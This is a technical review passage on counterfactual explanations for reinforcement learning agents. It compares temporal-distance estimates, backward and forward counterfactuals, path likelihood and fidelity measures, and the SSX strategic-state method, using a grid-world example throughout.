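In a small environment, a breadth-first search can compute temporal distance exactly, without estimation. It tries every action from the explained state, then from each new state it finds, and never examines the same state twice. On the grid, with 50 states and five actions, it checks at most 250 transitions to find the distance from P to every other state. For the distances between all pairs of states, Steccanella and colleagues note that the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, gives exact results. The number of steps it takes grows with the cube of the number of states, from 125,000 for 50 states to a billion billion for a million states.

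When states have continuous features, such as a car's speed, they can't all be listed. A search almost never reaches the same state twice, so it can't save work by skipping states it has already visited. It has to try sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of length five. Random transitions multiply the work further, because each sequence can end in many different states.

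Gajcin reports that one fixed-length simulation takes about 0.6 seconds in the highway task. At ten simulations per sequence, trying all 3,125 sequences would take about five hours per explained state. A bike-sharing task in the thesis has about 250 actions, so there are nearly a trillion sequences of length five. Gajcin therefore uses heuristic searches that try only promising sequences, but the first of these searches could still take up to an hour for one counterfactual in the highway task and in a farming task.

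### Learning the distance from recorded episodes

Researchers who train agents to reach arbitrary goals have the same problem and estimate temporal distance with neural networks. Steccanella and Jonsson (2022), in *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to turn each state into an embedding vector, so that the distance between two vectors matches the number of actions between the states. Training requires only recorded trajectories. If an agent was in s at step 20 and in g at step 35, then g is at most 15 actions from s. The true distance could be smaller because the agent may not have taken the shortest path.

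The training objective combines the squared difference between the learned distance and the observed number of steps with an extra penalty when the learned distance is larger. Suppose two trajectories connect the same two states, one in 9 steps and the other in 15. The squared differences alone would give the average, 12. An extra penalty with ten times the weight lowers this to 9.5, ignoring the scaling that the method applies to long distances. The learned distance is therefore close to the length of the shortest route that appears in the training data or can be pieced together from it, rather than the length of a typical route.

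This method used symmetric distances, and Steccanella and Jonsson aimed for the shorter of the two directions. For P and Q, the target would be 9 both ways, although no path leads from Q back to P. *Asymmetric Norms to Approximate the Minimum Action Distance* (2023) uses functions that allow a different distance in each direction. It notes that the precision of the estimate depends on the quality of the trajectories. For example, if no recorded agent ever found the door, nothing in the data shows that Q is nine actions from P.

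#### Quasimetric networks

A quasimetric network converts states into vectors and compares them with a formula that satisfies the triangle inequality whatever the network learns. This lets it combine trajectories, which researchers call stitching. For example, one recorded agent might walk from P to the door in four actions, and another from the door to Q in five. The learned distance from P to Q can't exceed the learned distance from P to the door plus the learned distance from the door to Q. If those two distances are accurate, the learned distance from P to Q is at most nine, even if no recorded agent made the whole journey.

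Steccanella and colleagues prove that temporal distance is the largest function that satisfies the triangle inequality, gives each state a distance of 0 from itself, and gives a distance of at most 1 between any two states connected by a single action. Together, these conditions limit the distance between two states to k if a route of k actions connects them. An earlier method, QRL, follows this idea directly by pushing states apart while keeping neighbouring ones close.

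Steccanella and colleagues combine the idea with step counts in a method called MadDist. They tested it in environments where they knew the true distances or could approximate them from a map, and it was more accurate than QRL and the older methods in all of them. They also used the learned distances in a simple planner that steers towards goals. In a giant maze, with only short trajectories to learn from, the planner reached 99% of its goals with MadDist, 95% with QRL and 5% with a symmetric method. In a maze with a four-legged robot whose recorded movements were purely random, the figures were 80%, 49% and 1%.

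The training objective contributed at least as much to the improvement as asymmetry did. When Steccanella and colleagues put their asymmetric formula into the 2022 method and changed nothing else, success in the giant maze fell from 58% to 22%.

#### Contrastive methods and chance

Contrastive methods train the representations of two states to be close if the states occur soon after one another in the same trajectory, and far apart if they come from different trajectories. According to *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, these methods work well over long distances, but they often estimate the distance under the policy that collected the data. If that policy took more steps than necessary, the estimates are too long. Quasimetric methods find shorter routes but fail when transitions are random or the data come from a poor policy.

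The paper's own method, TMD, starts with a contrastive estimate in a quasimetric network and adds two conditions. One is that the distance from a state to the same state with a chosen action is 0, because choosing an action takes no time. Together with the triangle inequality, this means that the distance from a state to a goal cannot exceed the distance from that state with any available action chosen, including the best one. The network's distances therefore can't continue to reflect the habits of whoever collected the data.

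The other condition is a discounted version of the hitting-time equation. For each action, it links the distance to the goal with the distances from the possible next states, weighted by each state's probability. The paper proves that repeatedly enforcing these conditions leads to the distance under the best policy, even when transitions are random, provided the data cover all states and actions.

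An equation that links each state only to the next one works poorly for long routes, because small errors add up over thousands of steps. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) therefore also compares a state with randomly chosen later points on the same trajectory. If such a point lies 50 steps ahead, one update carries information about the goal across all 50 steps. The method outperformed earlier ones on simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps and also worked with camera images from a real robot arm.

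However, those 50 steps are the ones the recorded agent happened to take, including its detours. Zheng and colleagues therefore prove a weaker guarantee than the TMD paper does. Under ideal conditions, their method yields a policy at least as good as the one that collected the data, but not necessarily the best policy.

### Learned distances in explanations

Gajcin's explanation methods count actions while running a simulator instead of using any of these estimates, so they need full access to the environment. Gajcin names this as a limitation and suggests learning a model of the environment when only recorded transitions are available. A learned distance would be another option. A method could convert a large collection of recorded states into vectors once, then quickly find those nearest to any state being explained.

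A learned distance is a single number, but Gajcin's other measures require the actual sequence of actions to estimate how certain the outcome is and to check whether the agent's policy would lead there.

Second, such a distance does not reliably identify unreachable states. MadDist pushes random pairs of states apart up to a chosen maximum, so it would probably give Q and P a large but finite distance. It would probably give a similar distance to two states that are reachable from each other but that no recorded trajectory connects.

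The third problem is accuracy at short range. An explanation needs the right order among states that are one, two or four actions away, whereas a planner in a maze needs to know roughly which way a goal hundreds of steps away lies. A high correlation over all pairs of states is weak evidence that the short-range order is right. A method could reduce all three problems by using the learned distance only to pick a few dozen candidates, then searching for an actual route to each in a simulator, if one exists.

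## Comparing alternative pasts

Suppose the agent starts in P, goes up four times and passes through the door. It is now in (3,5), where it moves right, and someone asks why it doesn't go up. As in Q, the agent can't reach any counterfactual state because the door is one-way. But five actions earlier it was in P, and from there it could have reached a different state. A method can still answer the question if it is allowed to start from an earlier state of the same episode.

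### Looking ahead and looking back

Gajcin calls a comparison state a forward counterfactual if the agent can still reach it from the explained state, and a backward counterfactual if the agent could have reached it from an earlier state. "If you earn more in future, your next application will succeed" is a forward counterfactual, which psychologists call a prefactual, while "had you earned more, this application would have succeeded" is a backward one. A model that makes a single prediction supports both sentences equally, because its inputs have no order in time. For an agent, the two directions require different searches and can lead to different states. In chess, for example, the moves that prepared an attack may explain it, and so may the position it is meant to produce.

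Gajcin separates the two directions partly because psychologists have found that people think about them differently. According to *Counterfactual and Prefactual Conditionals* (Egan and Byrne, 2004), people understand "if I had won the lottery, I would have bought a yacht" by keeping in mind both the imagined win and the real outcome of not winning. For "if I were to win the lottery", they think only of the win. A backward explanation may therefore make it easier to compare the alternative with what really happened.

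What people think about can also differ between looking back and looking ahead. In *Improving the past and the future*, Ferrante, Girotto and colleagues (2013) had participants fail a task. Participants imagined a better past by changing things outside their control, such as the time allowed, but imagined a better next attempt by changing things they could control, such as their strategy. A later experiment, in *Improving Physical Task Performance with Counterfactual and Prefactual Thinking*, clearly confirmed only the finding about next attempts. Participants who looked ahead averaged 6.71 thoughts about controllable things and 0.21 about uncontrollable ones. Those who looked back averaged 1.79 and 4.00, but with only 14 people this difference was not significant. Both experiments also concerned people's own performance, so the pattern may not hold for someone reading about an agent's.

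Such differences need not affect how well people understand an AI system. *Counterfactual Explanations for Prediction and Diagnosis in XAI* (2022) tested this in two experiments with 243 participants. One used a simulated system that advised dairy farmers on grass growth, and the other set the same kind of task on an alien planet. Backward and forward explanations were equally helpful to participants when they predicted an outcome from its causes and when they worked out a cause from the outcome. Gajcin cites this work as evidence that the two kinds evoke different cognitive processes, but its accuracy results give no reason to prefer either direction.

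### Counting from the point of departure

The backward temporal distance is Gajcin's count of actions from the point where two histories first differ. If both histories have k actions and first differ at action j, the distance is k − j + 1. For histories of five actions, the distance is 3 if they first differ at the third action and 5 if they differ at the first.

The agent's real actions on the way from P to (3,5) were up, up, up, up, right. Each of these alternatives also starts in P, and all of them end in (2,4), where the agent goes up:

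| Alternative actions | Backward temporal distance | Number of actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| up, up, up, up, down | 1 | 1 |
| up, up, up, down, up | 2 | 2 |
| up, up, left, up, right | 3 | 1 |
| left, up, up, up, right | 5 | 1 |

The same comparison state can thus be at distance 1, 2, 3 or 5, depending on the history that leads to it. A search for the most recent alternative would pick the first row, in which the agent reaches the door and turns back.

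Gajcin also accepts alternative pasts in which only chance events differ, as in "even if it had rained more, the fruit would weigh the same". If the farmer's actions are the same in both histories, the formula gives no distance, because it counts from the first action that differs. Counting from the first state that differs would solve this.

### Keeping the same luck

Random events can make it hard to compare alternative pasts. Suppose a harvest failed in a drought, and the farmer asks whether more watering would have saved it. RACCER-Rewind, Gajcin's algorithm for backward counterfactuals, restarts the simulator in an earlier state and runs each candidate sequence of actions several times, with new random events each time. In some of those runs it rains, which also improves the harvest, so the farmer cannot tell how much the watering contributed.

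*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) starts from a recorded sequence of states and actions and its total reward. The method searches for the alternative that changes at most k actions and has the highest expected total reward, keeping chance events as they were, as far as the record reveals them. It therefore explains why a whole process turned out as it did, whereas most of Gajcin's work explains a single choice of action.

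#### The causal model

The method treats each new state as the result of the previous state, the action and a noise variable that represents chance. The recorded new state rules out some values of the noise. The method then changes the action and computes what would have happened under the remaining values.

Suppose the door opens on one try in four when the agent moves right, and on one try in two when the agent rams it. The agent moved right and the door stayed shut. To find the probability that ramming would have worked on that try, we can model luck as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. Moving right opens the door if the number is below 0.25, and ramming opens it if the number is below 0.5. Since the door stayed shut, the number was at least 0.25. One third of the remaining range lies below 0.5, so the probability is 1/3. It would be 1/2 if a new number were drawn. If moving right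 had opened the door, ramming would certainly have opened it too.

These answers depend on an assumption. If luck consisted of two separate numbers, one for each action, the door would open just as often, but a failed move would say nothing about ramming, and the answer would be 1/2. Transition probabilities alone cannot settle which picture is right. Tsirtsis and colleagues adopt a model called Gumbel-Max, in which the new state is the s′ with the largest value of

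log P(s′ | s, a) + U(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the ordinary transition probability, and U(s′) is a random number drawn for each possible new state s′ from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided. With only two possible outcomes, this model gives the same results as using the single number.

Its main attraction is counterfactual stability, which means that a different action can replace the recorded new state with another only if it makes that other state more likely relative to the recorded one. This is a sensible reading of "the same luck", but no data can confirm it, because nobody observes the outcomes of both actions at the same moment.

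#### The search

The number of possible alternatives grows quickly with k, so Tsirtsis and colleagues use dynamic programming, which solves the last step first and works backwards. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with c changes still allowed. It is the larger of two values:

- R(s, a) + Σ P*(s′ | s, a) · h(s′, r − 1, c), where a is the recorded action
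- R(s, b) + Σ P*(s′ | s, b) · h(s′, r − 1, c − 1), where b is the best other action

R is the immediate reward, the sums run over all possible new states s′, and P* is the transition probability given the recorded luck at that step. Each action that differs from the recorded one uses up one allowed change. When no changes are left, only the first value is available.

The computation grows in proportion to n²mTk for n states, m actions, T steps and at most k changes. With 5 states, 11 actions, 20 steps and at most 3 changes, n²mTk is 16,500, whereas there are about 1.16 million action sequences with at most 3 changes.

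The record only narrows down what the random events could have been, so the same change can still lead to different states. The algorithm therefore returns a rule that gives the best action for each state, step and number of changes already made. Running the rule repeatedly produces a set of explanations, each with at most k changes. In tests on synthetic data, more randomness increased the relative improvement over the recorded outcome. The number of different explanations grew rapidly with k, so Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that a small k may be better if a person has to read them.

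#### Therapy sessions

The main experiment used records of 73 patients from a clinical trial of treatments for depression. Each patient had attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. The state was the severity of the patient's symptoms on a five-level scale, and the action was the session's theme, which the therapist chose from 11 options. The reward for each session ranged from 1 to 5 and was higher when symptoms were milder.

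With up to three sessions changed, the expected improvement was small for most patients, which suggests that the therapists' choices were already close to the best available in the model. The improvement exceeded 3% for one patient in five. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined one patient with an expected improvement of 9.5%. The suggested changes for this patient clustered at steps 10, 13 and 16. At step 10, the patient had begun to get worse again after an earlier recovery. The changes consistently replaced some sessions on cognitive restructuring, which works on patterns of thought, with behavioural activation, which works on activity. A clinical psychology researcher involved in the original trial considered this sensible, because cognitive restructuring is very difficult when symptoms are severe.

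That is encouraging, but it is one expert's opinion of one case. The data are also thin, with at most 1,460 sessions for 55 combinations of severity and theme, or about 27 each. The model assumes that the severity score captures everything relevant about a patient, but therapists may have chosen themes for reasons it does not reflect. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not show the explanations to the therapists who made the choices, and they name such a study as a next step.

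#### Which luck to use

Holding luck fixed suits questions about a particular event, such as whether this patient would have recovered. It is less suitable for judging a decision, because the decision-maker did not know how the chance events would turn out. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that even an optimal policy's actions can look wrong in retrospect. If a driving agent brakes for a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement, the best alternative under the same luck is to keep driving. Explaining why the agent braked requires sampling the chance events again, to include cases where the pedestrian steps out.

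### Distances between whole histories

The table of routes to (2,4) compares histories by how recently they diverged and by how many actions changed. Computer scientists who look for the causes of software errors have studied distances between histories more generally. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier, 2023) builds on the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's account of "if" sentences. On this account, "if C had not happened, E would not have happened" is true if the possible worlds without C that are most similar to the real one are also without E.

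Parreaux and colleagues treat each path through a system as a possible world. To test whether passing through C caused the real path to end in E, they find the closest paths to it that avoid C. C is a cause if none of these paths ends in E. This method removes a suspected cause and checks the outcome, whereas a search for a counterfactual state starts with a chosen outcome and looks for a small change that produces it.

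In one example, a driver heading north on a highway with three exits takes exit B, continues straight east through a town and gets stuck in traffic on access road B. Leaving at exit A or C would not have guaranteed a free road, because the driver could still have crossed the town to access road B, though with more changes of direction. The paths closest to the actual one use exit A or C and then go straight east. Both avoid the traffic, so taking exit B was a cause of getting stuck.

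Parreaux and colleagues compare three distances, each computed from a sequence of labels that describes the path:

- The prefix distance is 2⁻ⁿ if the first n labels agree, so paths that diverge later are closer.
- The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which the labels differ.
- The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other.

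If the labels are actions, the prefix distance ranks histories of equal length in the same order as backward temporal distance does, and the Hamming distance counts the changed actions, which is the number that Tsirtsis and colleagues limit. The result changes if the labels are states. The history that starts with "left" differs from the real history in one action, but it puts the agent in a different cell at all five later steps, so its Hamming distance rises from 1 to 5.

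The Levenshtein distance is useful when an alternative is only delayed. Suppose a car brakes, steers left, accelerates and steers right. If it waits one step before doing the same, every action moves one position later. An extended Hamming distance, which adds the difference in length, is 5, while the Levenshtein distance is 1.

The choice of distance can determine whether something counts as a cause. Parreaux and colleagues construct a system in which the real path has the labels abcd and passes through a suspected cause. Two other paths avoid the suspected cause and leave the real path at the first step. One has the labels abcd and a good ending, and the other has the labels abad and the same bad ending as the real path. Under the prefix distance, applied to the states themselves, both are equally close to the real path, so the suspected cause does not count as a cause. Under the Hamming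 distance, only the path labelled abcd is closest, so the suspected cause does count. Computers can check all three versions efficiently, but Parreaux and colleagues leave open which distance best matches people's idea of a cause.

They also compare strategies in games where one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. One of their distances counts the states in which two strategies choose differently. This is close to comparing two policies, and it can differ greatly from the distance between paths. A policy that differs from the agent's in a single cell may produce the same episode if the agent never enters that cell, or a different one from the first step if the episode starts there.

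### When the decisive mistake came early

A preference for late divergence can hide an earlier, more important mistake. Suppose a car follows another too closely for ten seconds and then crashes, and a violent swerve in the last half second would have prevented the crash. The swerve is the most recent alternative, but the short following distance explains the crash better. If the crash had already been unavoidable in that last half second, no alternative that late would be valid, and the search would have to go further back. The risk of hiding the earlier mistake is greatest when preventing the outcome at the last moment was possible but difficult.

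The psychological case for recency is also weaker here than it first appears. Gajcin bases the requirement on *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Byrne, 2019), a survey of research on human reasoning. But Segura and McCloy (2003) explain in *Counterfactual thinking in everyday life situations* that people tend to imagine changing the last event when the events are independent, and the first when each event causes the next. For example, when two people each toss a coin and win only if the coins match, the tosses are independent. If the coins differ, most people think the second person could most easily have changed the result.

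Even when events are independent, people's tendency to change the last one is limited. Segura and McCloy described a woman who did several household tasks before a car accident and asked participants how she might have avoided it. With nine tasks, 26% of participants changed the last one, and no more than 10% changed any other. With three tasks, participants did not choose the last significantly more often than the others. An agent's actions usually form a causal chain, because each action affects the state in which the agent chooses the next. For such chains, the research that Segura and McCloy cite suggests that people would tend to change an early event.

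Limiting the number of changes doesn't restrict when they happen, which is why the therapy explanations could begin at step 10. But this method has its own bias toward early improvements, because it adds up the rewards of all sessions and a lasting improvement counts in more sessions if it comes early.

Another option is to find the recorded action whose Q-value falls furthest below that of the best action available at the time, and show an alternative that diverges at that point. The Q-values should come from a source other than the agent, because errors in the agent's own estimates may have caused the mistake.

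The best point of departure also depends on the question. Someone who asks why a process ended badly needs to see the decisive mistake, however early it was. A recent departure is usually better for showing what the agent responds to in its current situation, because it leaves most of that situation unchanged. But recent alternatives can also misrepresent the agent. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, every alternative past contains at least one action that the agent would not have chosen. In the most recent route to (2,4), the agent turns back at the door, which it never does under its policy.

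## How likely the agent is to travel between two states

Path likelihood is the probability that the agent, following its own policy, travels a given path from one state to another. Temporal distance instead counts any action the environment permits, even one the policy never takes, such as turning back at the door in the grid.

The agent never visits Q under its own policy, so the nine-action path from P to Q has a likelihood of 0. If the policy instead chose between moving right and moving down with equal probability whenever both shortened the route equally, the first five actions from P would still be certain. After the door, the agent would have to choose down over right four times in a row, so the path's likelihood would be (½)⁴ = 1/16.

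Taking the negative logarithm turns this probability into a distance, −ln(1/16) = 2.77. Probabilities multiply along a path, so their negative logarithms add, and the shortest path is the most likely one. A step that is certain adds 0, and an impossible step makes the distance infinite. Different states can be at distance 0, so this is a quasimetric only in the looser sense.

This changes the explanation of why the agent goes up in P and not right. Under the original policy the agent never moves left from P, so (1,1) and T are infinitely far away, and so is Q. The cell at the door, (2,5), is at distance 0. This cell gives the most useful answer, but temporal distance ranked it only third. However, (3,5) and (4,5), where the agent also moves right, are at distance 0 too. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, path likelihood only separates the states the agent will visit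 from those it won't, so a method needs something else, such as temporal distance, to choose among the states the agent will visit.

The likelihood of one path can also be much lower than the probability of arriving. With random tie-breaking, an agent in (3,5) is certain to reach the goal, but it can take many routes. The most likely one, two moves right and then four down, has a probability of only ¼, which puts the goal at distance 1.39. Adding up the probabilities of all routes would give the correct probability of 1, but it would not give a single path to show.

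### Fidelity

Fidelity measures plausibility, the only one of Gajcin's five requirements for a counterfactual that concerns the agent's own policy. In the RACCER paper, Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of an agent that needs one of two keys to open a door and prefers the blue key to the red one. "It would have gone to the door if it had already picked up the red key" may be true, but this agent would not normally pick up the red key.

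The thesis has a similar example for semifactuals. A cautious medical system prescribes an expensive, effective treatment. One possible explanation is that it would have done so even if it had tried a riskier treatment earlier, but the system would never have tried one. Gajcin prefers "even if the disease had progressed more quickly", because the system could have ended up in that state through bad luck alone. Explanations can therefore use chance events to show an alternative past without changing how the agent chooses.

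*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026), which presents a software library that includes the RACCER methods, uses the word "plausibility" differently. In its bike-sharing test, a plausible state is one that respects three limits, for example that no station holds more bikes than it has room for. A state can respect all three even if the agent would never bring it about. The evaluation measures plausibility in this sense. It does not measure fidelity, which the paper still describes as the requirement that the path be likely under the policy.

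#### Multiplying or averaging

Let p₁, p₂, …, pₖ be the probabilities that the policy assigns to the k actions on the path, each in the state where the agent takes it. The 2023 RACCER paper defines fidelity as

1 − p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ

so lower values are better. The thesis instead describes fidelity as an average probability, and higher values are better. Because the same actions can lead through different states in a random environment, it also averages over simulated runs.

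If every action on a path has a probability of 0.9, the product of the probabilities falls from 0.9 for one action to 0.59 for five and 0.39 for nine, while the average stays at 0.9. RACCER already penalises long sequences through temporal distance, so using the product penalises them twice. The product is still the right way to calculate how likely the agent is to complete the path.

The average has a worse problem, because it can be well above 0 even when the path includes an action the policy never takes. On the path from P to Q, the original policy always takes the first five actions and never takes the other four. The agent will never complete this path, so the product is 0, but the average is 5/9, or about 0.56.

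The formula printed in the thesis differs from both. It divides by the number of simulated runs but not by the number of actions, so it sums the action probabilities within each run instead of averaging them. A run of four actions, each with probability 1, would score 4, but the thesis gives the range as 0 to 1, so the missing division is probably a slip. As printed, the formula would give detours higher scores, since every extra action adds to the total.

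A geometric mean, the k-th root of the product, would avoid most of these problems. It does not shrink just because a path is long, and it is 0 if any action on the path is impossible. With random tie-breaking, the path from P to Q would score 0.73.

#### Softmax and greedy agents

All these versions need the probability of each action. Some training methods produce a policy that gives these probabilities. A poker agent may need such a policy, because opponents could exploit predictable play. But the agents in the experiments of both the RACCER paper and the thesis were trained by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates Q-values. Once trained, such an agent is normally greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

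To get probabilities from the Q-values, both works use the softmax function, which gives action a in state x the probability

exp(Q(x, a)) / Σ exp(Q(x, b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* presents softmax as a way for an agent to explore while it is still learning. The version there divides every Q-value by a number called the temperature. At a high temperature the agent chooses all actions about equally often, and at a low one it nearly always picks the best. RACCER's formula has no such setting, which amounts to a temperature of 1.

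In cell (4,1), next to the goal, the Q-values range from 0.81 to 1. Moving right has the highest value, so a greedy agent always moves right. Softmax gives this action a probability of 0.22, barely more than the 0.20 it would have if the agent chose among the five actions at random. If the goal were worth 100 instead of 1, the agent would behave the same way, but softmax would give moving right a probability of more than 0.999. Fidelity therefore depends on the scale of the rewards.

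It can even reverse the ranking of comparison states. For three states in which the agent moves right, the results from P are:

| Comparison state | Actions from P | True likelihood | Softmax product | Softmax average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | left | 0 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| T | left, up | 0 | 0.039 | 0.199 |
| (2,5), at the door | up four times | 1 | 0.002 | 0.209 |

The product ranks the cell at the door last, although it is the only one of the three the agent will visit. Each step has a softmax probability of about 0.2, so the number of steps determines the order. The average ranks the cells correctly, but by a margin so small that almost any other term in a search would override it.

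In the thesis, no RACCER method reached an average fidelity above 0.32 in any of the four standard environments. Gajcin finds this unsurprising because reaching a counterfactual state often requires actions that the agent does not consider best. But an agent that chose at random among five to seven actions, the range in these environments, would average 0.14 to 0.20. If the reported figures are averages, as the text describes, only the highway results, 0.21 and 0.32, are above the level of random choice. Because of the softmax, it is impossible to tell how much these low scores reflect unusual actions and how much they reflect Q-values that are close together.

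Gajcin suggests using Q-values for deterministic policies because a likelihood of 0 or 1 doesn't show how far an action departs from the policy. A simpler way to use them would be to add up how far each action's Q-value falls below the best one available. This total is 0 for the route to the door and 0.07 for the step to (1,1), and changing the units of reward would not change the ranking. The total would measure the value lost by departing from the policy and would not be a probability.

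### Explaining the agent or advising someone

A path to a better outcome can also serve as advice, which researchers call recourse. In their 2022 survey, Gajcin and Dusparic include recourse among the desirable properties of counterfactuals and adapt it to reinforcement learning with an example from the strategy game StarCraft. If a user asks why the agent did not attack, the system can answer that the user must build an army before attacking becomes the best decision. The RACCER paper, published a year later, presents the action sequence as something users can carry out to get the result they want, but fidelity favours sequences that the agent would carry out anyway.

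In supervised learning, a person supplies the input, so one counterfactual can both explain the model's output and show the person what to change, but in reinforcement learning, the agent's actions help create the states in which it later decides. Gajcin's thesis therefore treats recourse, such as the advice to drive more slowly in the car-crash example, as a correction to the policy rather than an explanation of it.

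Gajcin illustrates the danger with a farming system that avoids pesticides and predicts a disappointing harvest. The explanation "More pesticide would have raised the yield" may be true of the field, but it misrepresents the system, which would not apply any. "More water would have raised the yield" describes a change closer to something the system might do.

The example is persuasive partly because the farmer's question is about the harvest. If the farmer asks why the system chose an action, a comparison with a sprayed field can be informative. If the system would water a sprayed field less, for example, that is a fact about its policy, whoever did the spraying. An agent that is unlikely to travel between the two states may have little experience of the comparison state, but its policy still determines what it would do there.

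Showing what would happen if the agent took an action it rejects can also explain why it rejects that action. Gajcin and colleagues themselves describe a walking robot that justifies turning left by showing that it would have fallen into a hole if it had kept going straight. Saulières lists six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an alternative, mostly by the rewards each collects. In one of them, by Alabdulkarim and Riedl, the user proposes one or more actions and the agent then follows its own policy.

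On the grid, a user could propose moving right in P. The agent would bump into the wall, stay where it is, then go up as usual and reach the goal one step later. Only the first action is unusual for the agent, and the comparison shows the delay it causes. Strictly requiring a high path likelihood would rule out this explanation. The requirement makes more sense when the unusual actions only serve to reach the comparison state and the reader never learns that the agent would not take them.

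Other researchers deliberately pursue recourse. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts its aim with Gajcin and Dusparic's and looks for alternative actions or policies that would achieve better outcomes. This suits a developer who wants to improve an agent. A low path likelihood is acceptable for this purpose because an improvement has to differ from what the agent does now.

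The statement "attacking is best once there is an army" explains what the StarCraft agent is waiting for only if the agent is about to build an army. If it would never build one, the statement describes what a different player should do. Path likelihood can distinguish these cases, provided that the probabilities reflect the agent's own behavior.

### Strategic State eXplanation

A person watching an agent may be less interested in what would change its next action than in where it is heading. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use path likelihood to answer this question. Their method, Strategic State eXplanation or SSX, divides states into groups called meta-states and selects a few states in each as intermediate goals, called strategic states. It works in four steps:

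1. Link each state to every other state, and give each link a weight of −log p, where p is the probability that the agent moves along it in one step.
2. Find the path with the lowest total weight between every pair of states. This is the most likely path.
3. Group the states so that likely paths connect the members of each group.
4. In each group, select states that many of the paths leaving the group pass through.

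The probability in the first step covers both the agent's choice and the environment's response, while fidelity covers only the agent's choice. If the grid's door opened on one try in four, the link through it would have a weight of 1.39, even though the agent is certain to try.

For the third step, SSX gives each state a vector by a standard technique called spectral clustering, in which well-connected states get similar vectors. It starts with random groups and then repeatedly moves each state s to the group Φ with the lowest value of

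(distance from s to the centre of Φ)² − η · C(s, Φ)

and recalculates the centres, until the total hardly changes. C(s, Φ) is the number of most likely paths that start at another state in Φ, end outside Φ and pass through s. The second term therefore pulls a state into a group if many of the group's exits lead through it, and η sets how strong the pull is.

In the fourth step, SSX uses the same count to select strategic states one at a time. It scores each candidate by its count, minus a penalty if a likely path connects the candidate to a state already selected. The penalty keeps SSX from selecting several states beside the same exit. In the group that contains the agent's final goal, the goal is the only strategic state.

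Suppose the ten lit cells to the left of the grid's wall form one group. After the door, the original policy passes through seven more states, including the goal. Each of the nine cells other than (2,5) therefore has seven outgoing paths, and all 63 paths pass through (2,5). Of these, 49 also pass through (2,4), seven through P and none through (1,1). SSX would select (2,5) first, and the explanation for going up in P would be that the agent is heading for the door.

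Grouping also helps with a weakness of measuring path likelihood between only two states. T and P are infinitely far apart in both directions because an agent that starts in one never visits the other. Yet the routes from both merge one step later, in (2,2), and lead to the same door. A method that uses the connections among all the states can group T and P together and separate them from Q.

#### Rooms or actions

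Luss and colleagues first tested SSX on Four Rooms, an 11×11 grid in which doors connect four rooms and the goal is in the upper right corner. SSX used only the connections between states under the policy, without a map of the rooms. With the number of groups set to four, its groups matched the rooms almost perfectly, and it selected the doors as strategic states. In each of the two rooms next to the goal's room, its top choice was the door leading directly to the goal's room.

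VIPER, the method used for comparison, imitates a policy with a decision tree and so groups states by action. In Four Rooms, states with the same action lay in several rooms, and within the lower left room, states with a different action split one group into pieces. The tree specifies the agent's action in each cell, but a person would struggle to describe any of its groups in words.

The groups match the rooms impressively well, but Luss and colleagues chose the number of groups to make them easy for people to understand, and four was the obvious number here. Doors would also stand out under many other policies, since an agent can't change rooms without going through them.

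A small version of Pacman better tests whether the explanation depends on the policy. Luss and colleagues trained one agent, EAT, to eat all the food and another, HUNT, to catch the ghost, which is possible only after eating a pill. In the same maze, EAT's strategic states showed Pacman eating food or avoiding the ghost and ignoring the pill. HUNT's strategic states showed him heading for the ghost after eating the pill, or keeping away from the pill while the ghost was near it.

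These strategic states, which show what the agent is aiming for, differ from the states that HIGHLIGHTS would select as important. In EAT's important states, Pacman is right beside the pill, where the wrong move would mean eating it and incurring a penalty, so they show what the agent has to avoid.

Pacman has too many states to list, so SSX considers only those within a few moves of the state being explained. When Luss and colleagues varied this limit between three and six moves, Pacman's position in the main strategic state shifted by about one cell on average. The ghost's position shifted by up to 2.6 cells, which they expected because the ghost moves at random. The ghost's position in an explanation therefore means little.

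#### The user study

Luss and colleagues then asked people to work out from an explanation whether the agent was EAT or HUNT. They received 37 responses from people with technical backgrounds, who were not necessarily AI experts, and removed five that were probably duplicates. Each participant saw one worked example of each type of explanation and then answered 20 questions, ten with SSX and ten with VIPER. For each method, half the questions were about EAT and half were about HUNT. Participants could also answer "Unclear".

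The VIPER version added pictures to the tree's rules to make the comparison fairer. Participants saw five rules, each with three boards highlighting where Pacman, the ghost and the pill could be. The SSX version showed groups of actual game scenes with the strategic state marked in pink.

Participants identified the agent correctly more often with SSX, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01). They answered "Unclear" to fewer than 5% of the SSX questions but more than 25% of the VIPER questions. They also rated SSX higher for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and ease of understanding (p < 0.00002 for all four).

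Luss and colleagues suspect that SSX did better because its groups are more intuitive and its strategic states are goals that people can follow. The study can't confirm this, because the two versions differed in format as well as in how they grouped states. A game scene is easier to read than a rule with three highlighted boards, and a scene in which Pacman chases the ghost might reveal HUNT however it was selected. Showing the same kind of scenes grouped by action, or picked at random, would separate the effect of format from that of grouping. Participants also only had to recognise one of two known goals, which is easier than predicting what an agent will do next or discovering a goal that nobody has described.

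## Distance inside the policy network

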